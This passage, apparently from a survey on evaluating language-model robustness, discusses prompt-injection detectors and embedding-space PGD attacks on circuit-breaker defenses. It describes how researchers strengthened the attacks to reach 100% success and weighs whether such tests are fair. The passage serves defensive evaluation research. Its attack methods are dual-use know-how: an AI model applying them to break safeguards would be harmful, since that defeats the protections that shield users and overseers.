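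A result in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) seems to contradict this view. Training a prompt-injection detector on simple paraphrases of attacks cut the success rate of much stronger adaptive attacks to below 10% on two benchmarks, with some loss of usefulness. Those attacks came from AutoDojo, which another team had found barely stronger than a fixed set of attacks when paired with a different language model. Until someone attacks the detector by other means, it is hard to tell whether the paraphrases made it robust or AutoDojo was too weak.

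### Is embedding-space PGD a fair test?

Since PGD works on embeddings, an evaluator could use it to test a language model as well as to train one. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) includes such a test. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning meant to interrupt a model as it starts to produce something harmful. The paper's embedding attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against one model and 9.6% against another.

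Schwinn and Geisler found those figures suspicious because the attack had no perturbation budget, and on images such an attack should always succeed. They stepped along the sign of the gradient instead of the raw gradient, the same correction that Tramèr and colleagues had made to Turning a Weakness into a Strength, and started from more meaningful text. The success rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also examined 20 responses during each attack instead of one, both rates reached 100%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against circuit breakers using only text, so in this case the success of the embedding attack had correctly indicated that the defense was vulnerable.

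*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that embedding attacks are also realistic for models whose weights anyone can download. It acknowledges that most threat models exclude these attacks because commercial services accept only text and an altered embedding doesn't transfer from one model to another.

The case against the test is that it gives the attacker too much power, and Schwinn and Geisler themselves call it unrealistically strong for proprietary models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks succeed almost every time against every defence it compares, so the test can't be used to rank those defences. A perturbation budget doesn't easily fix this, because the successful attacks hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings. In the study, the attacker was instead allowed to change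 only some of the numbers in each embedding, for example 112 out of 3,584. This makes the test easier to pass, but there is no clear way to choose a limit that matches what an attacker can do with text.

A more basic problem is that embedding-space PGD doesn't bound robustness to text. On images, PGD gives an upper bound because every success is a real adversarial example, but a set of altered embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any text. Let $R_{\text{text}}$ be the share of harmful requests on which no text of a given length can break the model, and $R_{\text{emb}}$ the share on which no embeddings of that length can. Embeddings include everything that tokens can express, so

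$$R_{\text{emb}}\le R_{\text{text}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{emb}}\le R_{\text{PGD}},$$

where $R_{\text{PGD}}$ is the share that survives the PGD attack. These inequalities don't say whether $R_{\text{PGD}}$ is above or below $R_{\text{text}}$. If the attack has a small budget, even the first inequality can fail, because the allowed region may contain no text except the original request.

Embedding-space PGD may still predict which models will resist text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under the two kinds of attack, though their p-value implies that they compared only four models. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 33 open models, with six standard text attacks that together tried 727 prompts for each harmful request. The text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request,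 compared with about five for the embedding attack. The embedding attack predicted success rates fairly well, but with 50 or more requests, asking the model directly without any attack ranked the models better. Across model families, direct requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the six attacks.

Beyer and colleagues used the six attacks with their recommended settings, so their results show how well a test that needs little compute predicts the results of other standard attacks. An adaptive attack could change the ranking. Embedding-space PGD is a fair test for a model with public weights. It is also useful for catching a weak evaluation or comparing versions of a model during training. It can't replace attacks that search over text when the target is a service that accepts only text.

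PGD applies directly to language models that also accept images, because the attacker can change pixels within an ordinary perturbation budget. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* includes a PGD test on such a model and reports that circuit breakers made it significantly more robust. The embedding attack in the same paper turned out to be far too weak, so the PGD result should also be tested with a stronger attack. The evaluator also needs a reliable way to judge the model's answer, which is still text even when the input is an image.
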